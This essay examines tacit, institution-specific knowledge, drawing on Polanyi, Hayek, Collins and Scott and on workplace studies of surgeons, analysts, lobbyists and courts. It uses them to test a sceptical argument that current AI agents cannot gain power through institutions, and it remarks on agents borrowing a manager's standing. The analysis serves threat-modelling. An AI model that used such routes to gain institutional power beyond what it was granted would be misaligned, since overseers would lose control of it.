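# Unwritten Institutional Knowledge and AI Agents

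## What institution-specific knowledge is and why it might hold AI back

Institution-specific knowledge is knowledge of how a particular firm, government office or court works, such as whose approval really counts or what to do when two computer systems have conflicting records for the same customer. It is of little use anywhere else, and people mostly learn it by working there. Some of it is written in manuals. The rest spreads by word of mouth or consists of habits that nobody has tried to describe. This matters for AI because companies now give work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Some people argue that these agents cannot gain power through institutions because they have no way to learn how a given institution works.

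California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays the state's unemployment benefits, took on thousands of new workers in 2020 as claims surged during the pandemic. Its training manual for claims processors was 800 pages long. In a passage from her book quoted in The Connector's *Born Under Punchcards*, Jennifer Pahlka writes that the manual alone doesn't teach anyone to do the job. Much of the job consists of workarounds that employees pass along to one another, that only some teams know, and that may not be written down. One man in a group of experienced processors called himself the "new guy" because he had been on the team for only 17 years.

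Hiring more staff did not solve the department's problems. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overseeing Improvements at EDD During COVID-19* (2020) reports that the department hired more than 5,000 employees and that managers took some experienced staff, who were scarce, off their usual work to train them. According to the California Government Operations Agency's *Strike Team Final Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* (2020), an experienced processor could work through only 24 claims a day by hand, and in early summer the department sent more than 1.3 million claims to manual identity checks. If each check took as long as an ordinary manual claim, they would take one experienced processor about 54,000 working days. The California State Auditor (2021) found that the department had quadrupled its available call-centre staff to more than 5,600, but that they were often unable to help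 callers. NBC Bay Area, citing the state's strike team of outside reviewers, reported that the new operators resolved only 1.4% of calls.

Unwritten knowledge may not explain all of that. NBC Bay Area's report blames a lack of training, and an undertrained newcomer may not know things that are in the manual. Government Technology describes the veterans as the people familiar with the 800 pages, which suggests that their advantage comes from having read them. This explanation is compatible with Pahlka's, but the numbers are not enough to distinguish between the two.

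*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives a cleaner case from physics, the early attempts to build a type of carbon dioxide laser called the TEA-laser. Many builders worked from circuit diagrams, which showed a capacitor joined by a lead to the top electrode. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so they naturally stood it on the bench, which left the lead too long for the laser to work. People who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser tended to copy that group's arrangement, with the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short and its inductance low, so the laser might fire. They could get this right without understanding inductance. The diagram was correct but did not show how long the lead should be, and at first hardly anyone knew that the length mattered.

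### Tacit, local, or both

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have not stated, or cannot fully state. Knowledge of the overhead capacitor was tacit but not institution-specific, since it would have applied in any laboratory. Institution-specific knowledge can also be explicit, as in the EDD's 800-page manual, which is nearly worthless outside one department in one state. The argument about AI depends on knowledge that is both tacit and institution-specific, such as the workarounds at the EDD.

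A language model trained on public text will not have learned the contents of an institution's confidential manual, just as it will not have learned advice that employees share only by word of mouth. The manual is much easier to supply, because it is already written down and someone can give it to the model immediately.

### Why so much stays off the page

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) begins with skills. He can say that he knows how to ride a bicycle, but not how he keeps his balance. He explains that a skilled person relies on many small particulars while attending to the whole they form. Polanyi holds that a person cannot rely on a particular in this way and attend to it at the same time, so someone who switches attention wholly to a single particular loses sight of what it meant. A veteran claims processor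 who feels that an application is "off" is attending to the application, and may be unable to list the cues behind that feeling. The short form of the claim, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from Polanyi's later book, *The Tacit Dimension*.

This explains why interviewing experts tends to produce thin manuals. Polanyi's point is about what experts can put into words, so other people may still be able to acquire the same knowledge in other ways, such as by learning from examples. Cyclists, for instance, don't learn to ride by being told how.

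In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argues that, besides scientific knowledge, people hold a large body of knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include knowing of a machine that stands idle part of the day, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. He notes that people in any occupation have much to learn after their formal training, and that they spend a large part of their working lives learning particular jobs. Hayek was arguing against central economic planning. Planners work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, and decisions often depend on those differences. He concluded that the person on the spot should make such decisions.

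Almost all of this knowledge can be put into words, as in "The second press is free on Thursdays." But it is spread across thousands of people, few of whom have a reason to write down their part, and any piece of it may be out of date within a month. Hayek emphasizes change, saying that no new economic problem arises as long as things go on as before. For a language model, this implies that even a complete record of an institution would go stale, so a model that learned everything about an office in January would need some way to keep up with changes by June.

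In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for practical knowledge that people gain through local experience. One of his examples is the harbour pilot. The captain of a large ship can navigate any ocean, but on approaching a major port he hands control to a pilot who knows that harbour's currents, shifting sandbars and unmarked reefs. Scott holds that this knowledge comes only from local practice, and much of it would be irrelevant in another port. He also cites an experiment by the philosopher Charles Peirce, who had people lift pairs of weights and judge which was heavier. With long practice they learned to detect minute differences, but they still could not say what they felt.

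Scott extends the idea from harbours to war, diplomacy and politics, where practitioners face opponents who adapt to them, which brings it close to the question of power. But he argues from well-chosen examples rather than measurements, and some of them suggest that local knowledge can be put into a simple rule, or that some jobs need little of it. According to legend, Native American farmers told European settlers to plant corn when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. That rule drew on a lot of local observation, yet it fits in one sentence and, by Scott's own account, works anywhere in temperate North America with oaks and squirrels. Scott also thinks a clerk who performs repetitive steps needs far less of this knowledge than a man who puts out oil-well fires. Institutions employ a lot of clerks, although the example of the EDD's processors suggests that their work may be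 less routine than it looks.

### Collins's three kinds, and which of them a model could get

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes kinds of knowledge that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" groups together. Collins had come to think that he mixed up three of them in his first paper, which he wrote in 1974 about the TEA-laser.

Relational tacit knowledge could be stated but isn't. Someone may be keeping it secret, or, as Collins puts it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the expert may not realise what the newcomer needs to know and so never mentions it. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and an individual has it only by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine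 can take over much of the work, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. An office equivalent might be knowing how blunt a letter to a particular judge can be before it counts as an insult.

Collins says that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do so with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may yet explain the social world scientifically. He also warns against sorting whole occupations into a single kind, because the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person trying to learn them. This makes cases like the EDD's hard to use as evidence. Seventeen years of getting up to speed could reflect subtle collective judgement or several hundred small facts that no one wrote down.

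In principle, a model trained on text can learn relational knowledge once somebody writes it down or records a conversation in which it comes up. Somatic knowledge matters little in most office work. The dispute is therefore about collective knowledge, and whether a model can learn it is not quite the same question as whether anyone can state it.

Collins and Thorne are doubtful, and cite a 2014 study in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. He asked whether they would follow it up, and they chose not to. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the author had little record of achievement. The journal and the paper seemed to draw on the same few names and citations, and the paper read like a familiar type of cranky attack on relativity. Collins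 and Thorne regard nearly all these judgements as tacit, and trace them to years of talk inside a closed circle of experts, to which language models have no access.

Some of the reasons on that list, such as an obscure journal or a thin record, look fairly easy to check from written sources. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might find similar criteria in the literature, but they think physicists would not trust a statistical substitute for judgement, which would reject every radical idea along with the cranks. Their main objection is more about access than ability. They expect models to handle fluent speech soon, if they don't already, and they imagine placing one among the physicists to learn as Collins did over 45 years. They think it would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that comes before the specialism, because people learn from talk through structured exposure.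 They also count emails and text messages between people who already know each other as a continuation of conversation. A physics community may never let a model listen in, but an employer that already stores staff messages can quickly decide to give a model access to them. Much office talk still leaves no record.

Some direct evidence also suggests that a model can learn more from examples than people manage to put into words for it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts, including which papers a conference accepted, which code changes a project's maintainers merged, and which jokes readers voted up. It compared three predictors on each of 42 tasks.

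- V used only computer programs, for instance one that counts how many software tests a code change fixes.
- VA used programs together with written criteria, which a language model applied to each text.
- VAT was a model trained directly on the texts and the verdicts.

The difference VAT − VA, which they call the articulability gap, is what training on examples adds beyond what the criteria can express. They expected the predictors to fall in this order because a written summary of data cannot contain more information than the data. The gap appeared in every field and was largest in peer review and creative writing. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, programs and words could express at least 85% of the preference. The gap tended to widen as more people took part in a judgement (correlation 0.46), which fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge.

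Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge, only that they ruled out a number of other explanations. Language models proposed the written criteria, so the gap may partly reflect criteria the models missed, though the researchers tried to estimate the value of those. The result suggests that a machine can learn unstated standards. But most of the tasks supplied thousands of past verdicts, many of them far more, and the standards were those of large communities. A committee that decides forty cases a year would supply far fewer verdicts, and its standards would be those of a much smaller group.

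### How a model can come to know something

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights over an enormous body of text to improve its predictions. They then usually fix the weights and release the model. The weights hold all the model's information from training, which goes no later than the date when the text was collected.

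Pahlka says an applicant for benefits could have a record in each of two EDD systems. Suppose experienced staff know which record to trust for each kind of claim, but have only ever told one another in conversation. No model would have learned this rule from training on public text.

The model could still get the rule from its context, meaning the text and records in front of it while it works. A supervisor can type the rule into the instructions, or the agent can open fifty old cases and infer it. This takes effect immediately without changing the model's weights, but the rule is lost when the session ends and the text is gone. Context is also limited in size, and a model may overlook a line buried in a thousand pages.

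Stored notes make up for part of this. The agent or a person saves the rule in a file, and the software puts that file back into the context when a similar case comes up. The weights again stay the same, so the agent is like an employee with a poor memory and a good notebook. This works only to the extent that someone recognised the lesson, wrote it down correctly and can find it again. Notes work very well for relational knowledge but badly for a feel for what a particular judge will tolerate, unless they include many actual letters and their outcomes.

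Finally, someone can update the model's weights again by training it further on the institution's own cases. Spangher and colleagues produced the full model in their experiment this way, by training an existing model of modest size on texts and verdicts. This training can pick up patterns that nobody has stated, and the model retains them without notes. However, it requires examples with known outcomes and may make the model worse at things it already did well. It also has to be repeated when the office changes its ways, which is the same difficulty Hayek described.

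When people say that AI "cannot learn on the job", they sometimes mean that the model's weights do not change while it works, and sometimes that the agent does not get better at the job over time. An agent can get better at a job even if the model's weights do not change.

### The argument in four premises

The sceptical argument draws on all of these strands. Power here means the ability to get an institution to act, for example to release money or reverse a decision.

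1. Gaining power through an institution requires knowing how that institution works.
2. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, so it is missing from training data.
3. People and machines alike can learn it only by long experience inside.
4. Current AI cannot learn that way.

Therefore current AI cannot gain power through institutions.

The argument is incomplete as stated, because "much of" the knowledge could be unwritten while the written part is still enough for someone's purposes. The second premise has to mean that the *necessary* part is unwritten. The argument covers only "current" systems, so its conclusion may not hold for later ones, and Collins and Thorne say something similar of their own claims. All four premises are also matters of degree. If each were only partly true, an agent would be slow and clumsy inside an institution but could still work there.

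Scott's remarks on politics support the premise that power requires knowledge of the institution, but Hayek's essay gives a reason to doubt it. Hayek marvels at how little each participant in a market has to understand. When tin becomes scarce, a higher price is enough to make its users economise, even if they don't know why it is scarce. A standard form or a court filing may work a little like a price, because it lets a stranger get an institution to act without knowing how it works inside. The useful evidence is historical and concerns people more than software. It includes how outsiders fare when somebody puts them in charge and how far impostors and fraudsters get.

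Studies of actual workplaces can examine whether the necessary knowledge is unwritten by comparing what staff do with their written instructions. These studies need to distinguish whether knowledge is unwritten from whether it is unavailable to an AI agent. Even if no document states a rule, an agent may be able to infer it from the emails, logs and case files that the work leaves behind. Experiments can test this by hiding a fact in a body of records and checking whether an agent finds it.

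The natural evidence for the premise about long experience is how long new employees take to match established ones, and how well agents perform in a realistic workplace that is new to them. The time people take may be misleading, though, because part of it is spent waiting for cases to arrive. A processor who handles 24 claims a day, 250 days a year, gets through about 100,000 claims in 17 years, but sees a type of claim that occurs once in a thousand only about every eight weeks. An agent that can read the old files does not have to wait. However, the files would need to show what the processor did and why it worked, which is far from certain for workarounds.

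The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that current AI cannot learn from experience. Researchers can test this by giving an agent a series of related tasks in one setting and measuring whether its work improves, preferably against a copy of the same agent whose notes they erase after each task. Results from real deployments are also relevant if the software and staff around the agent did not improve in the meantime. Improvement that comes only from better notes still counts, and its source matters to the argument only where the job depends on something that notes cannot hold.

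## Finding out how much of the knowledge is local and unwritten

Nobody can measure unwritten knowledge directly, because the people who have it can't list it. Researchers can instead study what happens when a skilled person moves to another employer, leaves or dies. General skill is still useful at a new employer, but knowledge of the old workplace is little use there, so if a mover's work gets worse, something local probably mattered. If an employer struggles to replace someone who has died, that person probably had something outsiders lack. But the missing thing may be good equipment or helpful colleagues, and most of the difficulty in interpreting these studies is telling such things apart from knowledge.

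### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

People who change jobs also gain experience, which confuses comparisons of their performance before and after the move. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, avoided this problem by studying heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital during the same months. Most of these surgeons were contractors, while the nurses, anaesthetists and technicians around them worked for a single hospital. The data covered every coronary bypass in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. The outcome was whether the patient died in hospital, adjusted for how ill the patient was beforehand.

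The researchers counted how many bypasses each surgeon had done in the previous quarter at the same hospital and how many elsewhere. About 18 more operations at the same hospital were associated with a risk of death 0.34 percentage points lower, a reduction of nearly a fifth from the 1.8% predicted for an average patient. Operations at other hospitals seemed to make almost no difference. The estimate for other hospitals is imprecise, but it differed from the same-hospital estimate at the 3% significance level.

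Something other than familiarity with the hospital might explain why surgeons do better where they operate often. For example, a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business can demand its best anaesthetist. To allow for this, Huckman and Pisano added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations to their analysis as a rough measure of influence. The benefit of local practice shrank by about a fifth, and the difference between local and outside practice was now significant only at the 13% level. The published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006), describes the evidence for familiarity as preliminary.

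The effect is also modest. Huckman and Pisano estimated that if a surgeon who split cases 60/40 between two hospitals moved them all to the main one, the death rate would fall from 3.00% to 2.68%, assuming the hospitals were equally good to begin with. That reduction matters a great deal to patients, but it is small enough to mean that surgeons took most of their ability with them. We also can't tell from the study how long the local part takes to learn, since a surgeon who was busy at a hospital last quarter may have been busy there for years.

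### Star analysts who change banks

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. All had appeared in a magazine's annual ranking of the best analysts in each industry, based on votes from the fund managers who used their research. When analysts switched banks, their performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. This happened even though the job looks unusually portable, since analysts who moved usually stayed in New York, covered the same industry and served the same clients.

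How far the analysts' performance fell depended on where they went. Those who moved between banks with similar capabilities did worse for two years, then matched those who had stayed. The drop was largest among those who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. A later paper, *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008), reports no significant decline among analysts who moved to a better firm or brought teammates with them.

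Local knowledge alone can't explain this pattern, because an analyst who moves to a better bank has as much to learn about the new workplace as one who moves to a worse bank. Either the better bank's resources made up for the missing knowledge, or the missing knowledge didn't matter much. The two-year dip among analysts who moved between similar banks is better evidence that it did matter. It also roughly indicates ramp-up time, the time a newcomer takes to match an established colleague.

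Even that dip has other possible causes. Groysberg and colleagues report that new coworkers often resented the star's pay, avoided the newcomer and withheld information. The analysts also chose when to move, and some may have left because they expected a decline. Fund managers also voted on qualities such as responsiveness and service, which depend partly on the bank's sales staff.

### What a death costs a firm

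Studying deaths avoids the problem of people choosing when to leave. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) used German social security records to study about 34,000 deaths at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. It excluded anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, so the firms probably did not expect the deaths. It then matched each firm to a similar one where nobody had died that year.

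Their test uses the pay of the surviving colleagues. If a firm could immediately hire an equally good outsider, a death would give it no reason to pay the survivors more. But their pay rose by about 0.6% in the following year, and they became slightly more likely to stay. Over five years the extra pay came to €4,241 per firm, or about 13% of what the average deceased worker had earned in a year. Firms also hired from outside, but made only 0.4 extra hires in the first year. Pay rose more for colleagues in the same broad occupation, who could presumably take over some of the work.

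Jäger and colleagues used these results in an economic model and estimated that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary. In surveys, employers usually put the cost of hiring and training at about one month's pay. The model's figure also includes the value of what the firm lost and the cost of retaining the other workers.

Some of this reflects the difficulty of finding anyone with the right trade, rather than the value of local knowledge. The estimated effect on the pay of colleagues in the same occupation was larger where few people nearby did that job, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the long run, only the deaths of workers with more than ten years at the firm had a significant effect on colleagues' pay. This would fit with local knowledge building up over time, but long-serving workers may also have been more skilled in general.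 The researchers had no suitable data on productivity, so they could not tell whether the work itself suffered.

A death is also a harsh test because nobody can call the dead colleague to ask where something is. When someone leaves for a competitor, the firm often gets a few weeks for a handover.

### What the unwritten part looks like

None of these studies describes what the missing people knew. Finding that out requires spending time at the workplace and watching. Julian Orr, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, did this with the company's photocopier repair technicians. Xerox gave them written step-by-step instructions for diagnosing faults. Orr's *Talking about Machines* (1996) describes how they actually did the work, and much of it is about their conversations.

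According to Books in Progress, the technicians solved their most baffling problems through discussion, and learned most from what Orr called "war stories", accounts of how someone had worked through an earlier fault. Technicians told them when they knew a lot of facts about a machine but couldn't yet see how the facts fitted together. A story could help them see which facts belonged together and what to check next. Stories told over lunch could also teach everyone else at the table.

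*Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (2008), a review of the book, reports Orr's view that technicians also had to maintain a relationship between themselves, the customers and the copiers.

Orr's technicians therefore had at least two kinds of unwritten knowledge. The first was which part to suspect when a machine showed a particular combination of symptoms. This is tacit until somebody tells the story, but it isn't very local, since the same model can fail in the same way in any building. The second was how a particular customer's staff treated their machine. This is local, and a technician transferred to another district would have to learn it again for the new customers. Employees may describe both as "things you only learn on the job". If someone recorded the first kind, an AI developer could supply it to every agent at once.

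In *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, Brown and Duguid (1991) conclude more broadly from studies of this sort that the way people work usually differs fundamentally from how their organisation describes it in manuals, training programmes and job descriptions. That supports the premise that much of the knowledge is unwritten, but it doesn't show that the unwritten part is necessary, since some departures from the manual keep a job from failing and others only save a little time.

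### Offices where the staff make the policy

In government, the manual can also leave out routines that front-line officials develop for themselves. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that the routines of officials such as teachers, police officers and welfare caseworkers effectively add up to the policy the public receives. These officials develop routines to cope because they have more clients than they can serve properly, their official goals are vague or conflicting, and supervisors can't watch every encounter. They might make some people wait, concentrate on cases that are likely to turn out well, or sort applicants into types and treat each type in a standard way.

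On this account, someone could know the law and the whole manual and still be unable to predict how an office will handle an application. The missing knowledge is local, since another office under the same law may have different routines. Staff also have a reason not to write some of it down, because an official who admits to favouring easy cases may get into trouble.

This supports the sceptical argument about AI less than it seems to, because whether local knowledge is necessary depends on whether someone is applying to the office or working in it. An applicant has to deal with the office's routines as they are, but a new official has discretion too, and can sometimes replace an old routine instead of learning it. The result may be worse for the public, but the decisions still take effect.

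### Courts and the people who keep coming back

The legal scholar Marc Galanter made a similar point about courts in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He contrasted "one-shotters", who go to court rarely, with "repeat players", who go often. Someone suing over a car accident is a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player. Galanter argued that repeat players tend to win even when the rules and the judge are fair.

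He gives a mixture of reasons. Repeat players know from earlier cases what to expect, so they can write the contract or keep the records that will help them later. They have specialists ready and get to know the court's staff informally. Because they have a reputation to protect, their threats and promises in bargaining are more believable. They can accept losing one case for the sake of the next hundred, and can settle cases that might set a bad precedent while fighting those that might set a good one.

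Only the first two of these advantages are mainly about knowledge, and much of that knowledge is general legal expertise. The others come from relationships, reputation, money or having many cases. A one-shotter who read a perfect guide to the court would still have only one case. Galanter calls his arguments speculations in his subtitle, and he did not measure how much each advantage contributes.

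In *Felony Justice* (1977), James Eisenstein and Herbert Jacob studied how criminal courts in Baltimore, Chicago and Detroit dealt with serious charges. They treated the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer as a "courtroom workgroup" whose members work together and depend on one another, even though the two lawyers are formally opponents. All three want to get through the caseload and avoid nasty surprises. As they become familiar with each other, they can predict what the others will accept, and they settle many cases by negotiation.

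A lawyer from out of town can read the statute, but may not know what sentence this group normally agrees on for a common burglary. A regular could quickly tell them, or they could work it out from past cases. It is harder to earn the prosecutor's trust that they will keep an informal promise. Lawyers usually gain the knowledge and the trust together, because both come from years of working in the same courtroom.

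### When a lobbyist loses a contact

Lobbying offers an unusually good chance to separate the effect of having contacts from the effect of knowing how an institution works. Some American lobbyists used to work for a senator. When that senator leaves office, the lobbyist immediately loses a powerful contact but still knows how the Senate works.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that the revenue a lobbyist generated fell by 24% when the senator they had once worked for left office. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior or sat on more powerful committees. If clients had been paying only for knowledge of Senate procedure, there would have been no reason for the sudden drop.

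The separation isn't perfect, since a lobbyist also knows what that particular senator cares about, and that knowledge becomes nearly worthless on the same day. The remaining 76% doesn't measure expertise either, because it may come from other contacts. Revenue also reflects what clients believe they are buying, which may differ from influence over laws.

Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi compared the value of lobbyists' contacts and expertise more directly in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, published in 2014. When a politician moved to a different committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to start working on the new committee's issues, whereas lobbyists who mainly sold expertise would be expected to stick to their subjects. Expertise counted too, as some specialists had access even to politicians of the opposite party, but connections brought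 a more consistent pay premium than expertise did.

Together, these papers suggest that a person can gain some political influence through knowledge alone, but that contacts are very valuable and don't come from reading.

### Telling knowledge apart from everything else a newcomer lacks

One way to test whether what is missing is knowledge is to imagine giving a capable newcomer a complete and accurate written account of it. If the newcomer could then do the job, the missing thing is knowledge. If not, it may be a skill that takes practice, or something that depends on other people.

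Relationships, trust and formal standing all depend on other people. A relationship means someone will take your call or do you a favour. Trust is other people's expectation that you will behave well, usually because you have done so before. Formal standing means you are authorised under the rules to act, as when your signature can release a payment or your licence lets you appear in court. A clerk who knows every procedure still can't approve a grant if the rules reserve that for the director.

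It matters which of these is missing, because people get them in different ways. Someone with authority can grant formal standing in a minute, and the recipient doesn't have to learn anything. Chief executives hired from outside and political appointees start with plenty of formal standing and very little local knowledge. Clients without contacts can hire a lobbyist who has them. An AI agent that sends requests in a manager's name may borrow the manager's standing, as a human assistant does. Trust usually takes longer, though a newcomer may get some from the reputation of whoever sent them.

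Relationships and knowledge also affect each other. The star analysts' new colleagues resented them and kept information from them, so the analysts knew less. An agent could have the same problem if staff stop writing things down once they know it reads their messages. Knowledge can also improve relationships, as when a newcomer earns trust by knowing the files better than anyone expected.

### A procedure for sorting know-how

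When someone says a job requires years of inside knowledge, it helps to list the specific things a person would have to know and ask the same questions about each.

1. **Is it written?** Check the manual, but also check whether staff follow it. If they do something else, the item to examine is what they do instead.
2. **Is it local?** Ask whether a competent person from a similar institution would already know it. If so, a model may have learned it from public text, or a developer could supply it once for every customer.
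3. **Is it needed?** Find out what goes wrong without it, how badly, and whether there is a slower way to get the same result. The answer may differ for someone who wants to do the job well and someone who only wants the institution to act.
4. **Who would tell you?** If any colleague would answer a direct question, the item is easy to get once the newcomer knows to ask. If only a friend would answer, the obstacle is a relationship. If nobody could put it into words, the newcomer will need examples or practice.

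The table applies these questions to cases like those above. The answers are illustrative, and a real office would have to check its own.

| Item | Written? | Local? | Needed? | Who would tell you? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two conflicting benefit records to trust | No | Yes | Yes, for those claims | Any experienced processor |
| What a confusing set of copier symptoms means | Not at first | No, it applies to the whole model range | Yes, for that fault | Other technicians, in a story |
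| How one surgical team likes to work | Rarely | Yes | It improves results, but surgeons manage without it | The team, partly, but it takes practice |
| The usual sentence for a common burglary in one courtroom | Perhaps only in past cases | Yes | Useful for bargaining | A local defence lawyer |
| Getting a senator to return a call | Not knowledge | – | Often valuable | Nobody can pass it on by telling |

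Staff can say fairly well whether knowledge is written down and whether it is local, but they are less reliable on whether the job requires it. Groysberg and colleagues found that 85% of the people they interviewed on Wall Street believed an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank, but the results when analysts changed banks suggested otherwise. People can also overestimate how much local knowledge matters, since a veteran may have an interest in believing that nobody else could do the job. An easy check is to see what goes wrong when the veteran is on holiday.

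## Setting the yardstick: how long people take to learn a new workplace

Even if an office depends heavily on local knowledge, newcomers may pick it up in a week, so the sceptical argument holds only if the learning is slow. Knowing how long people take also makes it easier to judge agents. If a good human hire needs eight months to catch up, an agent's clumsiness after two weeks is little evidence of whether it can catch up too.

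### How to time a newcomer

Researchers can measure ramp-up time by using output records, such as the number of customer problems a support worker solves per hour, to find when a newcomer's figures reach those of established colleagues. They can also use supervisors' ratings, which cover work that is hard to count, or ask employers how long a new hire usually takes.

These methods give different answers, partly because they measure different endpoints. People can be qualified for a job long before they stop getting better at it. Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, asked Danish managers how long a new worker takes to reach the point where more time at the firm brings no substantial gain. About half said one year was enough. The paper contrasts this with an American household survey in which more than 80% of employees said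 a person could become fully qualified for their job within a year.

Prior experience also affects how long learning takes, because someone new to an occupation has to learn the trade as well as the workplace. Each method also has weaknesses. Output records exist only for jobs with countable output, and they can miss poor quality. Supervisors may judge newcomers by a lower standard, and managers who answer surveys rely on memory. Average output and ratings can also rise without anyone learning, because weaker newcomers leave.

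### What employers report

Caplin and colleagues received answers from 2,747 firms. Each manager estimated how many years a new hire aged 35 or older with no relevant experience would need to reach full productivity in the firm's most common occupation. The table gives these estimates.

| Occupation group | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs requiring a high level of knowledge | 2.9 | 3 |
| Management | 2.3 | 2 |
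| Farming | 2.3 | 2 |
| Skilled manual work | 2.3 | 2 |
| Jobs requiring a medium level of knowledge | 2.2 | 2 |
| Sales and service | 2.0 | 1 |
| Office work and customer services | 1.8 | 1 |
| Machine operation and assembly | 1.6 | 1 |
| Unskilled manual work | 1.5 | 1 |

The shortest possible answer was one year, so a job that people learn in two weeks counts as taking a year, and the averages for simpler jobs are probably too high. Firms' answers also varied a lot within each occupation group, and the group explained only about 6% of the overall variation.

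These figures combine learning the occupation with learning the firm. To separate them, the survey also asked about newcomers who had done similar work elsewhere. On average, someone with at least ten years of outside experience would still need about eight months (0.7 years). In jobs that take a beginner five years or more, outside experience cut the average from 5.9 years to 1.1. Most of the learning in those jobs would therefore be useful at other firms, and a language model may already have some of it from public text. The remaining time is a rough estimate, based only on managers' opinions, of how long the local knowledge takes to learn. Caplin and colleagues checked the managers' answers about wages and occupations against official records, but no such records exist for productivity.

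### Outside hires and people promoted from within

*Paying More to Get Less* (Bidwell, 2011) used supervisors' ratings to compare workers hired from other firms with workers promoted from within into similar jobs at the American investment banking arm of a financial company. The data covered 5,260 workers between 2003 and 2009, including traders, analysts, lawyers and IT staff. Supervisors rated how far workers had met their targets and how competent they were, and ranked them against others at the same level.

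The promoted workers got better ratings than the outside hires for about the first two years, after which the two groups' ratings converged. The outside hires had more experience and education, and the bank initially paid them about 18% more. The dip in performance for star analysts who moved between similar banks also lasted about two years.

If the bank had simply promoted better people, because it knows more about its own staff than about applicants, the difference should have lasted. Bidwell also followed the same individuals over time and found that the outsiders did improve, so they didn't catch up only because the worst of them left. He thinks the most likely explanation is that they learned skills specific to the firm. Alternatively, managers may have come to trust them and rated the same work more generously. The promoted workers also had a head start on the job itself, since a promotion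 doesn't always change someone's duties straight away.

A smaller group of staff had been promoted and moved to a different unit at the same time. They already knew the bank, but their ratings were often close to those of the outside hires. This suggests that much of the useful knowledge was specific to a unit or role, and that knowing the bank in general helped less. The evidence is weak because there were few such workers.

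Bidwell's two years is much longer than the eight months in the Danish survey. The jobs were different, and the survey concentrated on each firm's most common job, often an entry-level one. The ratings also don't measure how far behind the outsiders were. On the scale for meeting targets, 90% of scores fell in two adjacent grades, so a newcomer with a lower rating may have been doing nearly as much useful work.

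### A simple learning curve

A formula makes it easier to see what a ramp-up time does and doesn't tell us. Let p(t) be the newcomer's output after t months, as a share of an established colleague's output:

p(t) = 1 − (1 − p0)e^(−t/T)

Here p0 is the share the newcomer manages on the first day. T is the number of months the remaining gap takes to shrink to about 37% of its size, so a smaller T means faster learning.

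Suppose that p0 = 0.4 and T = 3 months, which are invented values and don't come from any of the studies. The newcomer starts at 40% of the established colleague's output and reaches 57% after one month and 78% after three. They reach 90% when 0.6e^(−t/3) = 0.1, which gives t = 3 × ln 6, or about 5.4 months. The total output lost is the area between the curve and 1, which is (1 − p0) × T = 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 months of the colleague's work.

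Ramp-up time depends heavily on the level that counts as finished. The same newcomer reaches 80% after 3.3 months but needs 12.3 months to reach 99%, so two careful researchers could report ramp-up times of three months and a year for this person.

The formula also separates starting ability from learning, which people often confuse when they discuss AI. If an agent starts at 70% of a colleague's output and never improves, the human newcomer overtakes its monthly output after about two months but takes nearly five months to match its total output. An agent that cannot learn could therefore still be worth using for a short job, or in an office where people keep leaving.

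The formula assumes that newcomers improve smoothly and eventually match their colleagues, but real learning is less even and some people never catch up. The formula also leaves out the time colleagues spend training newcomers and the damage from beginners' mistakes.

### Outsiders and maintainers working on the same code

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has compared how long the same work takes people who know a workplace and people who don't. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) took five recent issues (requests to fix or change something in the code) from one of METR's own code repositories. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, and asked outside contractors to do the same work.

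METR obtained times from both maintainers and contractors for only four tasks. Three each took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor between 69 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's version still needed changes before the maintainers could use it. Overall, METR reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

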